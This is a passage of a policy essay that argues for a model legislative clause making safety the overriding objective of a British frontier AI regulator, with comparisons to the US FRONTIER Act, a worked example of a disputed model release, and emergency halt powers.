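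A common objection to strict priority is that it would forbid every release, since no model is free of risk. That is true of lexical priority, which required refusal in the example of the three plants whenever refusal was possible. The clause avoids this by giving the regulator an objective it can achieve. The regulator must approve any model that meets the floor. To get more safety than the floor requires, it can impose conditions and weigh their cost, much as the American nuclear regulator does when it seeks more than adequate protection.

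The objection is stronger for future models, because it may be impossible to show with reasonable certainty that a very powerful one is safe. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the AI Security Institute told the prime minister in its November letter that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods are sufficient to control substantially more powerful systems. If that is right, the clause would keep such systems off the market until someone developed better methods. The economic losses could be very large, but the clause is meant to hold systems back until they can be shown to be safe. Legislators who find those losses too large should write a lower floor into the Act, where voters can see it.

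### The floor and the burden of proof

The words "reasonable certainty" come from Canadian and American pesticide law. The standard is weaker than proof but much stronger than a finding that benefits outweigh risks. A lenient regulator could still become certain too easily. A numerical limit would be firmer, but nobody could yet apply one reliably. For now the regulator would have to publish tests of what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to defeat, and replace those tests as attackers and evaluators learn more.

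The Commons business committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept. The model clause gives them less freedom, because Parliament sets the minimum level of safety and ministers can only raise it. In contrast, the FRONTIER Act lets officials narrow its coverage but not widen it. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the bill. A British Act should let the regulator lower the threshold.

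Putting the burden of proof on the developer follows the EU's rule for new pesticides. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, makes a related argument for strict liability, that victims "can't prove what they can't see" when the safety choices stay inside the labs. A regulator with inspection powers sees more than a victim, but the American aviation regulator had such powers and still didn't understand the 737 MAX's flight software. The developer knows its own model best and can test it at any time, so the regulator should decide against the developer if the evidence is inadequate.

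This rule would be hard on a small company that couldn't afford the tests. The Center for AI Policy would exempt developers that spend less than $1bn on training, which protects start-ups but assumes that an AI system that costs less to train can't be as dangerous. The model clause has no exemption based on size. Under its competition objective, the regulator could share test equipment with small developers or accept a cheaper test that is just as reliable.

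Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report worries in the technology sector that regulation could stifle software that developers keep updating after release. The clause therefore requires a new approval only for changes that could materially raise the risk, such as giving the model unsupervised access to the internet. Fixing a spelling error in a menu wouldn't need one. Ludlam and colleagues also doubt that one body could understand AI in every industry. This is a good objection to the general AI body proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but the frontier regulator would leave hospital software and legal research tools to other bodies.

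### Where growth counts

The clause includes growth because a regulator that ignored cost would have little reason to prefer a two-month test to an equally good six-month one. The words "so far as reasonably possible" and "facilitate" in the growth objective come from British financial law. The objective would influence how quickly the regulator handles applications, which format of evidence it accepts, and which of two sufficient safeguards it requires.

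The clause excludes growth from the other decisions, following *Whitman*, the American air quality case. The public can also challenge a decision that took growth into account, because paragraph 4 makes growth an irrelevant consideration, like the unrelated promise in the Wolverhampton supermarket case. But a regulator that secretly worried about investment could still write that it was reasonably certain of the model's safety, and a claimant would have trouble proving otherwise.

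Delay can also weaken security when defenders need a powerful model quickly. The exception for named users is meant to address this without bringing economic benefits into the decision. Any exception can become a loophole, and the American exemption for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico shows the danger of broad ones, so this one requires a list of users, an end date, and access that the regulator can withdraw. It could never cover the publication of a model's weights.

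Paragraph 5 exempts the regulator from the general growth duty, which ministers could otherwise extend to it by order, and from the steers planned under the Regulating for Growth Bill.

No British Parliament can stop a later one from repealing any part of this clause, and judges generally apply a later Act that plainly contradicts an earlier one, even if it doesn't mention the earlier Act. Paragraph 5 can only make accidental or quiet repeal less likely. The FRONTIER Act similarly provides that no other law authorises a different way of halting a model for imminent catastrophic risk "unless such provision expressly refers to this section". Such a rule would have made no difference in the Tellico case, because Congress exempted the dam by name. The rule works better against orders and guidance, which ministers can issue with much less publicity than an Act.

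### Halts on incomplete evidence

Paragraph 6 follows the European pesticide judgments and *Angel Flight*, which let regulators act before the evidence was conclusive. It also guards against the kind of threshold that delayed the American benzene limit.

The FRONTIER Act allows something similar for a short time. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before any technical assessment, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

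These are sensible limits, and the 60 days in the model clause serve the same purpose. The main difference is that the bill requires the danger to be "imminent", which it defines as "present or impending", while the model clause requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. In its letter, as UA.News reports it, the AI Security Institute warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had started. A regulator that had to wait until such a danger was impending might have very little time left.

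Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a narrower emergency power, in an amendment that 11 British MPs support but the government does not. A minister could shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. Data centres would also have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. A frontier regulator would need data centres to do the same, since an order to stop a model is useless if nobody can carry it out.

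Anthropic's draft would involve a judge before the halt, and a developer has some reason to want that. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The resulting suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to the Straits Times. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Officials with that much discretion could punish a company for its politics.

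If a judge had to approve every halt beforehand, understanding the evidence could take days, and the AI model might do its damage in hours. Publishing reasons and allowing a court challenge afterwards is a better safeguard against abuse. The model clause requires the regulator to publish ministers' messages and its reasons for every halt. The FRONTIER Act requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones. The same paragraph of the model clause requires the regulator to explain itself whenever it considers growth, which Britain's financial regulators don't have to do for each decision.

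This wording doesn't provide staff, money or independence, and no priority clause could have made up for the shortage of staff in the American office that supervised Boeing. The Act could require developers to pay fees directly to the regulator, and limit the regulator's head to a single fixed term so that ministers can't offer reappointment as a reward. Even then, a hostile government could leave posts empty.

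### One disputed release

Suppose a developer applies to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The developer's tests found that its safeguards stopped 998 of 1,000 requests for help with an attack. The regulator's own evaluators got past them in 30 of 100 attempts, using a new method. The developer replies that this method is too slow for real criminals. A rival country has just approved a similar model. The release would be worth £3bn a year to Britain, so delaying it three months for more tests would cost £0.75bn.

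| Option | Duty to have regard to safety and growth | Growth as a secondary objective | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Lawful unless irrational | Doubtful, but arguable | Unlawful |
| Release to everyone through the developer's own service | Lawful | Lawful if the regulator finds that it advances safety | Unlawful while the evaluators' results remain unanswered |
| Release to 40 named security teams | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if their controlled use meets the floor, or under the 90-day exception |
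| Refuse general release until after more tests | Lawful | Lawful | Required unless the developer shows that the model meets the floor |

Under a duty to have regard to safety and growth, the regulator can lawfully choose almost anything. It can record the evaluators' results, note the £3bn and the rival's approval, and then either allow the model's release or refuse it. Neither the developer nor a worried hospital would have much chance of overturning the decision in court, so the result depends mostly on who runs the regulator and which ministers have lobbied it recently.

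A secondary objective like the one in British financial law requires the regulator to find a safety reason for the release before it considers growth. It can easily find one here, because defenders would use the model to repair software. Once the regulator accepts that argument, growth and the rival's approval become reasons to prefer a general release to a limited one. A cautious regulator could instead find that a general release makes attacks more likely and refuse it. Ranking safety above growth therefore rules out few decisions when each side has a plausible safety argument.

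Under the model clause, the unresolved dispute counts against the developer, which must either show that the evaluators' method wouldn't work in practice or fix the safeguards and apply again. The £3bn is irrelevant to that question. If the rival country shares its test results, the regulator can use them as evidence, but it can't consider the business that Britain might lose by waiting. An application to publish the weights fails even if the safeguards improve, because the regulator must assume that users will remove them.

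The developer's best argument is that criminals can already use the rival's model, so another one adds little danger. Under the clause, this isn't enough. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar view, ignoring information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the source isn't another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). If the argument were enough, each country could cite another's approval, and a single careless regulator would set the standard for everyone. Still, a British refusal wouldn't stop criminals abroad from using the rival's model. If the evaluators are wrong, Britain will have lost £0.75bn and gained very little.

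Under this clause, a lenient regulator could still accept the developer's explanation about speed and approve the release, and a court would hesitate to disagree with it about software testing. But the regulator would have to publish its reasons for discounting its own evaluators' results, and the approval would be unlawful if a document showed that it had relied on the £3bn. If the developer fixes the safeguards, the regulator must approve the model and should choose the cheapest monitoring conditions that keep the model within the floor.

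### An American version

After *Loper Bright* and *Michigan v EPA*, an American version would have to expressly bar the agency from considering cost, authorise it to define terms such as "reasonable certainty" by rule, and avoid the word "appropriate". The FRONTIER Act requires officials to update the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans as they find "necessary or appropriate", and a company could argue that this wording obliges them to consider cost.

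Paragraph 5 would have to name the presidential orders that require agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and bar the White House from giving instructions about growth. The choice of agency also matters. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision on halts to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the official responsible for AI security but can overrule that person. A separate agency whose head serves a fixed term would be somewhat better protected, although the President might still be able to dismiss the head.

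The bill also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A lawful military project that went badly wrong might therefore fall outside the emergency power. If Congress keeps the exclusion, it could name the only programmes covered and have another body hold them to the same floor.

The mandate would need a separate clause on how it relates to state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about transparency, independent audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, as would the bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would copy several state laws into federal law, strengthen the federal testing centre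 and then displace the states.

Developers can fairly complain about having to satisfy fifty different laws. But if the federal test is only whether benefits outweigh risks, displacing state law could remove stricter protection before anyone knows whether the federal agency works. An American clause could let states require more than the federal minimum, or leave state law in place until the agency has staff and has published its tests.

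The clause looks unlikely to pass Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. The November 2026 midterm elections also left different parties in control of Congress and the White House.

Still, there is more interest in strong measures than that record suggests. The Institute for Law & AI reports that senior officials considered licensing frontier models before release, much as the government approves medicines. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. If Congress created that agency without ranking its goals, the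 agency's first head could choose the terms on which the pause ended.
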